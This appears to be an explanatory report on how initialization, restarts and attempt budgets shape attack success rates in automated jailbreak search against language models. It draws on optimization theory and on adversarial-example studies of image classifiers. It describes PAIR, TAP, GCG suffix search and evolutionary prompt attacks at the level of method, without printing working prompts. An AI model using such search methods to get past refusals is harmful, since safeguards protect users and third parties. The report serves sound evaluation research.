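# How starting points and restarts affect the measured success of automated red-teaming

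## What is automated red-teaming, and where do starting points and restarts enter it?

Automated red-teaming uses software to search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware, and red-teamers try to get past the refusals so that developers can fix the weaknesses. People can do this by hand, but it is slow and somewhat expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions, a second to answer them and a classifier to flag offensive answers. The chatbot under test gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the half a million generated questions, or 3.7%.

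The usual measure today is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set on which an attack works. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models, with a shared set of 510 harmful behaviours. The rate can be low for recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that one automated search succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 requests against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and on 5.0% against its Fable 5.

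Such a percentage depends on the model, but also on where the search began, how often it restarted and how many tries it had. Much of the published evidence on this comes from models from 2023 and 2024, so it is useful for understanding how search behaves, but not for judging how well current models resist attacks.

### The loop and its vocabulary

An automated attack tries to get a *target model* to carry out a *request*, which is one harmful task. The attack sends the target model an input, and a *judge* decides whether the response counts as a success. If it does not, the attack revises the input and tries again. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) gives this loop as a ten-line algorithm, which takes a request, an initial attack and a budget of K rounds. When the judge reports a success, the algorithm stops and returns the attack that worked. Otherwise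 it produces a criticism of the failed attack, and an attacker model uses the criticism and the history so far to write the next one. After K rounds without a success, the algorithm returns "failure", which means only that these K rounds did not work.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe most adaptive attacks, including those by human red-teamers, as loops of this sort. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that the judge can be a language model, a fixed rule or a small classifier. Some studies use one judge to guide the search and another to count successes. Franco used a fast scorer to guide the attacks, then counted an apparent success only if at least four of five other models agreed. Judges also make errors, and a longer search creates more chances for them.

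This report defines several terms that the literature uses loosely. An *attempt* is one response from the target model that goes to the judge. A *run* is one execution of a search from one *starting point* (or initialization), which may be a prompt, a suffix or a whole population of prompts. A run can contain one or more attempts. A *restart* is a new run on the same request, from a new starting point or with new randomness. The *budget* is the limit on the search, which researchers count in attempts, calls to the target model, steps, computation, money or time. A *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a run. A *seed prompt* is a written prompt that a search receives as starting material, and is unrelated to the random seed.

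PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another. Franco ran it with eight parallel streams of up to twelve refinements each. Each stream is a run, seven of the eight are restarts even though they run in parallel, and the budget is 96 attempts per request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran PAIR with three streams of up to three refinements, or nine attempts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say it uses up to 60 responses from the target model. Two papers that both report a result for "PAIR" may therefore have used budgets that differ tenfold.

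### Four kinds of search

Gradient-guided suffix search requires access to the target model's weights. Its best-known form is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that adds an *adversarial suffix* to the request. The suffix is a string of tokens (the word pieces a language model reads) that changes the response and often looks like gibberish. Zhang and Wei (2024) describe one step of GCG in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*. The program computes a loss, a number that is low when the target model is likely to open its answer with a set phrase of compliance. It uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist promising replacement tokens for each position in the suffix. It then draws a batch of random one-token swaps from these shortlists, computes the loss of each altered suffix and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. The starting point is the initial suffix. A restart uses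 a different initial suffix, or the same one with a new random seed so that the program draws different swaps.

By default GCG takes 500 such steps with 512 candidates each, which Beyer and colleagues count as 256,000 forward passes through the model. The target model then generates one response for the judge, so all this computation produces a single attempt. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per suffix for models of seven billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, which helps to explain why researchers may hesitate to restart GCG. Zhang and Wei repeated a short version of 20 steps with five random seeds, on 100 requests to Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. The success rate averaged 75.0% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. This spread is small, but it describes the total over 100 requests, and the attack may have succeeded on different requests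 each time.

Evolutionary search works on a population of prompts. It scores each prompt by the response it gets, keeps the best and produces new prompts from them by mutation (altering the wording) and often by crossover (splicing two prompts together). Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of AutoDAN, a genetic attack, with a batch of 256 candidates, an elite of 12 and 100 search steps. In newer systems, a language model does the mutation. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes an attack in which one model rewrites the prompts, another grades each response from 0 to 10, and the program stores the survivors in partly separate subpopulations. The starting point is the initial population, which is usually derived from seed prompts; *AutoRISE* (2026) starts from a portfolio of nine attack techniques. A restart builds a new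 population or reruns the old one with a new random seed. Rerunning the old one may be only a partial fresh start, because every later prompt descends from the same few ancestors.

An attacker model that rewrites prompts doesn't need access to the target model's weights. It receives the target's last response and writes a new version of the prompt. In PAIR, each revision builds on the previous one. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the search behind Franco's 8.5%, the revisions form a tree, and the program cuts the weak branches. The attacker may be an ordinary model with instructions or one trained for the job. OpenAI's GPT-Red was trained for it. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model for breaking a varied set of defender models that trained alongside it. It can also try out drafts on the target before it submits a final attack. The starting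 point consists of the request, the attacker's instructions and the first prompt it writes. A restart clears the history, including any useful feedback and any dead end, but it doesn't change the attacker's tendencies. When Perez and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Restarting that attacker with new random seeds would mostly produce more questions about invisibility.

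Plain repeated sampling sends the same request to the target model many times without revising it. It relies on chance, because the model normally draws each next token at random from a probability distribution. The starting point is the request as written, and each attempt is a complete run, so each repetition is also a restart. A variant, Best-of-N, applies a randomly chosen change to the prompt on every attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends Best-of-N as a stronger baseline for new attacks than plain repetition. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token, repeating the same request adds nothing because the response is always the same. HarmBench evaluates models with greedy decoding.

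### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose a test set holds n requests. Write J(qᵢ, yᵢⱼ) = 1 if the judge accepts the j-th response to request qᵢ as a success, and 0 if not. With one attempt per request,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, y_{i1}).$$

With k attempts per request, a request counts as soon as any of them succeeds:

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le j \le k} J(q_i, y_{ij}).$$

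The maximum is 1 if at least one of the k judgements is 1. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) gives both definitions and uses "ASR" without a suffix to mean ASR@1, but many papers use it for the success rate of a search with dozens of attempts.

Both formulas divide by the number of requests. If each of 100 requests gets ten attempts, and 30 requests yield exactly one success each while the rest yield none, ASR@10 is 30%, although only 3% of the 1,000 attempts worked. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while the metric is the share of goals reached.

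Not every study follows this convention, so the denominator is worth checking. Franco divides successes by attempts. Trying six fixed disguises (such as ciphers and role-play frames) on each of 7,826 requests makes 46,956 attempts, and the 80 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 give a rate of 0.17%. If each success came from a different request, the share of requests would be 1.0%. The same table reports 8.5% for TAP, but that figure is a share of requests because the study counts an entire tree search as one attempt. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if all k attempts succeed. For an attack that works half the time, five independent attempts give a success rate of 97% if at least one must succeed and 3% if all must succeed.

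### How repetition raises the number

The effect of k can be worked out for a simple case. Let p be the probability that one attempt on a given request succeeds, the same for every attempt, and let the attempts be independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Hence

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with p = 0.01, where one attempt succeeds 1% of the time. With 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%. With 10 it would be just under 10%, and with 300 it would be 95%. The model and the quality of each attempt are the same in every case, but a reader who saw only "1%" in one paper and "60%" in another would naturally conclude that the second model was far weaker.

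The same arithmetic holds for whole runs. If a run from a randomly chosen starting point succeeds on a request 20% of the time, five independent runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An evaluator who runs the search once will therefore report a very different success rate from one who restarts it four times, even for the same attack on the same model.

Real searches only partly satisfy the assumptions. An attacker model's attempts depend on its earlier failures, so its tenth may be better than its first or may repeat the same mistakes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicate prompts, independently drawn variations and adaptive attacks each produce a different curve. In the extreme case of greedy decoding with an unchanged prompt, every attempt gives the same result, so a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Requests also differ in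 difficulty, so a single p cannot represent a whole test set. The formula is best used as a reference case, but it is enough to show that an ASR reported without its k is hard to interpret.

### Why a failure is ambiguous

A successful attack shows that at least one input made the target model comply, so if the judge was right, the weakness is real, however long the search took. One success doesn't show how often the attack would work again or what resources it would take.

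When an attack fails, the model may resist every input of that kind, or the search may have missed the ones that work. For a GCG suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. A default run examines at most 256,000 of them, all within 500 swaps of its starting point. Perez and colleagues write that if no generated question draws a harmful reply, that is evidence of low risk on the distribution of questions tested. This is a much narrower claim than that the model is safe. Beyer and colleagues note that publications often fail to state details such as initialization clearly, so a reader may be unable to tell how narrow the claim is.

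The ambiguity has misled researchers. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences again, using searches tuned to each defence and given far more resources. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new searches raised the rate above 90% against most of the twelve. The original rates were low largely because the original searches were weak.

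## Why can a search that failed succeed when it is started again?

Most automated attacks improve a prompt step by step, and such a search can get stuck. Where it gets stuck depends on where it started and on the random choices it made. Optimization researchers studied this problem in scheduling, logic puzzles and engineering design long before there were attacks on chatbots. Their results explain why a new run can succeed where the last one failed, and when a new run is wasteful.

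### Local optima and basins of attraction

In a simplified suffix attack, the search tries every one-token swap, moves to the suffix with the lowest loss, and repeats until no swap lowers the loss. The suffix where it stops is a *local optimum*, which may still be too weak to make the target model comply. A suffix that works may be only three swaps away, but the search will miss it if the first of those swaps raises the loss.

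*Iterated Local Search*, by Lourenço, Martin and Stützle, treats a local search as a function that takes a starting point and returns a local optimum. Many starting points lead to the same optimum, and together they make up its *basin of attraction*. A restart helps if the new starting point lies in the basin of a better optimum.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible starting points. The search ends at optimum A from 900 of them, at B from 80 and at C from 20, and only C makes the target model comply. A run from a random starting point then succeeds with probability q = 0.02. If the evaluator draws each starting point independently, at least one of r runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ʳ, the same formula as for repeated attempts. This gives 2% for one run, 18% for ten, 64% for fifty and 87% for a hundred. An evaluator who ran the search once would probably end at A and record a failure,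 even though the same search can find a working suffix.

The quantity q is the share of starting points, drawn from the evaluator's distribution, from which a particular search succeeds. It therefore depends on the search and the distribution as well as the model. For example, if the search could swap two tokens at a time, some local optima would disappear and the basins would have different boundaries.

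The formula also overstates the value of restarts that resemble each other. If 20% of the available prompt templates lie in a basin that leads to success, five runs from independently chosen templates have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. If the evaluator instead picks one template and starts all five runs from slightly reworded copies of it, the runs may all fall into the same basin, which leaves the chance at 20%. A paper could accurately describe either procedure as five runs.

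Independent restarts become less effective as problems grow. According to Lourenço and colleagues, local search on large, typical instances finds solutions that are on average a fixed percentage worse than the best possible, and the results cluster more tightly around that average as the instances get larger. Many much better solutions exist, but a random start becomes less likely to lead to one. An attack is easier in one respect, because it only needs a prompt good enough to pass the judge. To find better solutions, Lourenço and colleagues alter a local optimum that the search has already found and search again from there, which amounts to a warm start. If the alteration is too small, the search often falls back to the same optimum, and if it is too large, the method becomes random restarting.

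They also say that a good first starting point matters most when the search is short. In a longer search, its effect on the final result depends on how quickly the search becomes independent of where it began.

### Heavy-tailed run times

Some searches always succeed eventually, but the time they need varies greatly from run to run. The classic example is *backtracking search*, which builds a solution piece by piece and returns to an earlier choice when it meets a contradiction. This method is complete, meaning that with enough time it either finds a solution or proves that none exists, but attacks on language models have no such guarantee.

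Programs of this kind took exceptionally long on some problems, and researchers at first thought those problems were unusually hard. According to *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs*, Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) clarified this in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*. They found that run times were just as erratic when a randomized search was repeated on one typical problem, so much of the apparent hardness came from the search.

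Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, ran one program 10,000 times on the same puzzle. The program had to complete a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. Half of the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% still hadn't finished after 100,000 backtracks. The puzzle and the program were the same each time, so the difference must come from the program's random choices.

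A run time X has a *heavy tail*, in their definition, if for large x

$$P(X > x) \sim C x^{-\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 2,$$

where C is a positive constant. The smaller α is, the more slowly the share of unfinished runs declines. With α = 0.5, a limit a hundred times longer reduces that share only tenfold. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average of a sample keeps jumping as new runs come in. The estimates of α for eight combinations of problem and program ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. A real puzzle has finitely many possibilities, so its true mean is finite, but the power law was a good approximation over several orders of magnitude.

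Gomes and colleagues explain that in many problems, a few critical variables largely determine all the others. A run that happens to set these correctly first finishes almost at once, while a run that makes a bad choice early on can spend an enormous amount of time trying every arrangement of the less important variables, none of which can work.

Restarting cuts unlucky runs short and gives the search more chances at a lucky one. On another Latin square, the program, limited to 300 backtracks in total, failed about 70% of the time without restarts and about 0.01% of the time when it restarted after every four backtracks. *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions* reports a similar gain on logic problems. Problems with 500 variables took about a day without restarts, while the same computer solved problems with 1,000 variables in 15 minutes with them.

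A small example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose a run succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise needs 10,000 steps. Without restarts, the expected cost is

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 10{,}000 = 9{,}001 \text{ steps}.$$

Now stop every run after 10 steps and start again. For a search that restarts until it succeeds, Auger and Hansen (2005), in *A Restart CMA Evolution Strategy With Increasing Population Size*, give the expected cost as

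$$E(T) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,E(T_{\text{fail}}) + E(T_{\text{success}}),$$

where p is the probability that one run succeeds. The first term is the expected number of failed runs times their average cost, and the second is the average cost of the run that finally works. Here p = 0.1 and every run costs 10 steps, so the total is 9 × 10 + 10 = 100 steps, a ninetieth of the cost without restarts.

Restarting a search can greatly raise its measured success rate, even when the target, search method and total budget stay the same. For example, if a 300-step run and a 10-step run each succeed 10% of the time, thirty independent 10-step runs use the same budget as the long run but succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

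### When to restart, and when not to

The example works because the cutoff, the point at which the program abandons a run, is exactly right. With a cutoff of 9 steps, the search would never succeed at all. Gomes and colleagues measured the effect of the cutoff on a planning problem that involved moving packages by truck and aeroplane:

| Cutoff (backtracks per run) | Share of runs that succeed | Mean total backtracks to a solution |
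|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff, fewer than one run in a hundred succeeds. Someone who chose a cutoff by the success rate of a single run would pick the longest one in the table, which takes about 165 times as much search effort per solution.

Restarts lower the expected total run time if, at some point, a run that hasn't yet succeeded is expected to need more steps than a new run would. In the worked example, a run that fails at step 10 has 9,990 steps to go, while a new one needs 9,001 on average. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) gives a quick check, which is that restarts help whenever the median run time is less than half the mean. If the program stops each run at the median, half of the runs succeed, so it needs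 two runs on average. The expected total run time is then at most twice the median, which is less than the mean.

Some run-time distributions fail the general test. If a run is equally likely to need any number of steps from 0 to 100, a run that has reached step 50 without succeeding needs 25 more on average. A new run would need 50, so restarting at that point adds 25 steps on average. For exponential run times, where the chance of success in the next step is always the same, restarts neither help nor harm. Lorenz also examines the log-normal distribution, which other researchers have observed in the run times of genetic algorithms. Restarts always help with this distribution, but the gain is marginal unless the run times are widely spread.

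In practice, the evaluator rarely knows the distribution in advance. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a schedule for this situation in 1993. The lengths of the runs, in some basic unit, are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two runs of a given length, the program does one run of twice that length. Most runs are short, but longer ones recur regularly, so the schedule eventually reaches any cutoff. According to Lorenz, its expected run time exceeds that of the optimal strategy only by a logarithmic factor, whatever the distribution of run times. If the best fixed cutoff needs T steps on average, the schedule needs at most on the order of T log T.

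In the worked example, with a unit of one step, the schedule's runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps all fail, and only runs of 16 or more can succeed. The schedule needs about 660 steps on average, which is much worse than the ideal 100 but far better than 9,001. Gomes and colleagues found that it often converged too slowly in practice. They point out that its analysis assumes no prior knowledge of the problem and no time limit. Red-teamers always have a time limit, and they usually have some prior knowledge from earlier requests.

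Restarts don't help on every problem. On a problem about stacking blocks, Gomes and colleagues found no sign of a heavy tail in the run times, and randomized restarts reduced the time only from 30 minutes to 23. They also found no heavy tail in the run times of a local search method on the package-delivery problem. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) reports that restarts harmed every search strategy it compared on a problem called Market Split. It also says that each restart must explore a different part of the search space, either because the search is random or because it has learned from earlier runs. One of the strategies it tested kept its learned weights from one run to the next.

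These results come from problems with exact rules, and they don't show that attacks on language models have heavy-tailed run times. Experiments on the models are needed to settle that. The reasoning about when starting a new run is better than continuing an old one still applies.

### How the first population limits an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search begins from many points at once, but its start still matters because crossover can only recombine what the population already contains. If candidates are strings of bits and every member of the population has a 0 in the seventh position, crossover can never produce a 1 there. *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (2016) defines the *convex hull* of a population as the set of all strings that repeated crossover can produce from it. This set contains every string that matches the population in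 the positions where all members agree.

A small random starting population may lack bits that the search needs. With four random strings of 100 bits, each position has a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong in all four, so on average about six positions are wrong in every string, and crossover alone can't repair them. With ten strings, the expected number falls to 0.1. *Significance-based Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018) discusses a search that samples only from inside the convex hull. Earlier researchers had proved that this search succeeds quickly on a standard test problem if the population is at least 8 log₂(4n² + n), where n is the length of the string, and it uses a suitable restart strategy. For strings of 100 bits, that means a population of at least 123.

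Mutation can restore missing bits, but usually only a few at a time, and the altered candidate must score well enough to survive. Something similar probably applies to prompts. If all the seed prompts rely on role-play, crossover will produce more role-play, and any other approach has to come from mutation. A language model doing the mutation could in principle write anything, but if told to revise a prompt, it may stay close to the original. *CIXL2* (2011), a paper about a crossover method, says that in many cases initialization determines whether the search succeeds.

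Selection then narrows the population further, because high-scoring candidates leave more descendants. After some generations, most members may be near-copies of one ancestor. This is called *premature convergence* when it happens before the search has found a good region. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives an example from soft robot design. An earlier project had evolved robots with many different body shapes, but the variety came from separate runs. Within each run, most shapes were similar because the search had found one local optimum and spent most of its time there.

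One response is to restart with a larger population, as Auger and Hansen did with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method for problems with continuous variables. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud of points, moves the cloud's centre towards the best ones and adapts its shape and width. On one noisy test function, the cloud shrank too fast and the search converged prematurely. When a run shows signs of stalling, such as no change in the best score over many generations, their method starts a new one from a random point with twice the population. In ten dimensions, the population began at 10 and grew to as many as 640. The idea came from *Evaluating the CMA Evolution Strategy on Multimodal Test Functions*, in which Hansen and Kern found that larger populations gave much better results on six of eight functions with many local optima.

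Auger and Hansen compared their growing-population scheme with restarts that kept the population small. In 60 test cases with many local optima, the growing population was significantly better in 29 and significantly worse in 4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of population size, because the initial cloud in the growing scheme was also a hundred times wider. On one of the functions where the growing population did worse, small populations converged faster, which left enough budget for more restarts, and these visited more local optima.

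In later tests on 28 functions from a 2013 competition, Loshchilov found that a scheme with two kinds of population, which also varied the initial width, usually outperformed the growing population. *Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking the IPOP-CMA-ES on the Noiseless Testbed* reports a more even result. The growing population was up to twice as fast as the two-population scheme on some functions, but it failed to solve three others that had little overall structure. An evaluator with a fixed budget could therefore reasonably choose either a few broad runs or many narrow ones. The better choice depends on the search landscape, which the evaluator usually doesn't know.

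### Archives that keep varied solutions

Another response to premature convergence is to stop different kinds of candidate from competing with each other. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced, does this with a grid. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into intervals, so that every combination of intervals is a cell. The algorithm then works as follows:

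1. It generates a number of random candidates, measures the features and the performance of each, and places them in the matching cells. If several belong in one cell, only the best stays.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and creates a new candidate from its occupant by mutation, crossover or both.
3. It measures the new candidate and finds its cell. If the cell is empty or its occupant performs worse, the new candidate takes the place.
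4. It repeats the second and third steps until the budget runs out.

A tall robot survives until a better tall robot appears, even if every short robot is faster. This preserves intermediate solutions that can later lead to better ones. When the researchers traced the ancestry of some of the best solutions, they found that the ancestors often came from distant parts of the grid, so a search confined to one region might never have found those solutions.

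Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on the design of small neural networks that recognize patterns. They gave it and three other methods the same number of evaluations and ran each one 20 times with different random seeds. MAP-Elites filled more cells with better solutions, and its best solution also beat that of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that searched only for the best solution. They call these data preliminary. They also compare MAP-Elites informally with an older method of their own, whose results varied so much that they had to merge 30 runs to get a clear map. A single run of MAP-Elites gave a similar map, so in that case variety within one run replaced many restarts.

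Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations. Its archive also keeps only the kinds of variety that the user defined. Some red-teaming systems now use grid archives like this. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that has cells for combinations of risk category and attack style and starts from a set of weak examples.

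Mouret and Clune note that a cell may be empty because no candidate has the features it represents, or because the search failed to produce one that does. A failed attack is ambiguous in the same way.

### What "no free lunch" means for a standard attack

All these remedies work on some problems and fail on others. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that this is unavoidable in a precise sense. Let f be a problem, that is, a function that assigns a score to every point in a finite search space. Let d be the sequence of scores that an algorithm has seen after m evaluations at different points. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

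$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over all possible problems. Since any measure of success that depends only on the scores is a function of d, the two algorithms have the same average performance.

In the smallest useful case, each of three prompts either works or fails on a given model, so there are eight possible models. An attacker who tries any two of the prompts succeeds on six models and misses only the two on which both prompts fail. No rule for choosing the second prompt can do better, even if it uses the result of the first attempt, because across all eight models the result for one prompt carries no information about the others.

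Some attacks on real language models can still be better than others, because the theorem's average gives every conceivable problem the same weight, and most of these are pure noise in which neighbouring points have unrelated scores. Language models tend to give similar responses to similar prompts, and attacks that exploit this can beat random guessing on every model that anyone actually builds. The theorem also counts only distinct points, so a search that keeps returning to prompts it has already tried can be worse than one that doesn't. Finally, it assumes that a point always has the same score, which isn't true of a model that samples its responses at random.

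A good record on one set of problems can't by itself justify confidence on another. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalizing from tests of one algorithm, with one setting, on a few sample problems. Even when a problem has structure, the person choosing the algorithm must know what that structure is and choose an algorithm that uses it. A standard attack relies on assumptions about how models fail, such as that progress on the loss leads towards compliance. If that assumption doesn't hold for a new defence, the attack may do no better than guessing, and its success rate will fall even if other inputs still get past the defence. This may partly explain why tailored searches broke most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked again.

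The same paper also concludes that, without assumptions about the problem and the algorithm, a search's results so far provide no basis for predicting its later results. A thousand failed steps are evidence about the next thousand only if the evaluator has some reason to think the untried prompts resemble the ones that failed.

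## What did tests of image classifiers show about random restarts?

Researchers attacked image classifiers for years before they attacked chatbots, and many defences that seemed to work had been tested only against weak attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later found the same pattern in defences for language models. The image studies are useful here because they measured the effects of longer runs, more runs and different attacks separately.

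### Projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is a slightly altered image that a classifier gets wrong. The evaluator sets a limit, ε, on how far each pixel may move. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ε is usually 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which became popular in the form described by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. One run works as follows:

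1. The program adds a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel. This is the starting point.
2. It computes the gradient of a loss that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
3. It moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has left its allowed range, the program moves it back to the edge. This is the "projection".
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and checks whether the label is now wrong.

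In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters, L the loss and Π the projection. A restart goes back to step 1 with new random numbers, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run does. Papers in this field usually count the first run as a restart, so their "20 restarts" are 20 runs. They report *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower number.

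Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to defend classifiers, by training them on images that PGD had altered, a method called adversarial training. Their MNIST classifier had a robust accuracy of 93.2% against one run of 40 steps and 91.8% against one run of 100. Twenty runs lowered these figures to 90.4% and 89.3%. The strongest attack used 50 times as many steps in total as the weakest and lowered accuracy by about four more percentage points.

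Madry et al. ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They inferred that other gradient-based attacks would not find points with much higher loss, though they acknowledged that isolated ones might exist. Other researchers then relied on PGD with its default settings to test very different defences, though nobody had checked whether the losses for those defences were as uniform.

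### The logit-pairing case

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a defence that trains a classifier to give similar logits (raw scores for each label) to an image and its attacked version. The paper reported that this defence raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model. Raising the number of attack steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered the model's accuracy significantly, and using up to 1,000 steps lowered it to 0.6%. The loss around each image was bumpier than in an ordinary classifier, which slowed the attack but did not stop it. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figure came from other, unreleased models, so the two percentages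 may not describe the same network.

More steps were enough in that case, but in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues found cases where they were not. They also tested two variants that need less computation: clean logit pairing, which pairs unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits. The table shows robust accuracy under three versions of PGD.

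| Data and defence | Default, one run | More and larger steps, one run | The same, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% (10,000 runs) |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% (10,000 runs) |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% (10,000 runs) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% (100 runs) |
| Tiny ImageNet, released adversarial logit pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% (100 runs) |

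The default settings were poor because the steps were too small. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the allowed range for a mid-grey pixel is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that randomly starts near the wrong edge can't reach the other one. Larger steps fix this, and they account for most of the fall in accuracy on the two photograph collections. On MNIST, restarts lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing by another 34 points, but took up to two million steps per image instead of 40.

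Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images. A loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, guarantees success, because the classifier then gives the correct digit a probability below 10% and must give at least one of the other nine a higher one. On some images, only runs with a good starting point reached this level, so the basins of attraction described earlier also occur in a real attack.

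The adversarially trained classifier lost fewer than five points to the same 10,000 runs. Restarts therefore distinguished a defence that had removed many weaknesses from one that had mostly made them hard to find. Adversarial logit pairing also remained robust on MNIST, at 88.9%, so the retest did not refute every version of logit pairing.

A search can also appear to have converged when it has only stopped improving from one starting point. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that lengthening PGD to 100 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 runs of that length, Mosbach measured 52.9%. Mosbach's test used a sample of 1,000 images, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an evaluator who only increased the number of steps would have seen almost no change and could easily have stopped there.

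### Starts that differ only in pixels

Random starts with different pixels can produce nearly the same classifier outputs, so many starts may amount to only a few different ones. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) measured how far apart a classifier's outputs were for different random starts on the same image. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance was only 0.38.

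Their solution is to choose starts that produce different outputs. For each run, the program draws a random number between −1 and 1 for every label. It then takes two gradient steps that change the image to raise the scores of labels with positive numbers and lower the scores of labels with negative ones. PGD starts from the resulting image. This increased the average distance about 17-fold, to 6.41. After two ordinary PGD steps, the average distance was only 0.43.

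Tashiro and colleagues kept the computation equal by shortening each PGD run by the two extra steps the new starts required. With 20 runs per image, the new starts lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.06% to 44.45%. The improvement over ordinary random starts was 1.2 points on ImageNet and only 0.1 on MNIST, perhaps because the MNIST network is simpler and its outputs follow its inputs more closely. These differences are small, but achieving them by adding ordinary restarts takes far more computation. On the CIFAR-10 model, a carefully tuned PGD attack with ordinary random starts needed 180,000 steps per image to reach 44.51%, while the new starts reached 44.45% with 400.

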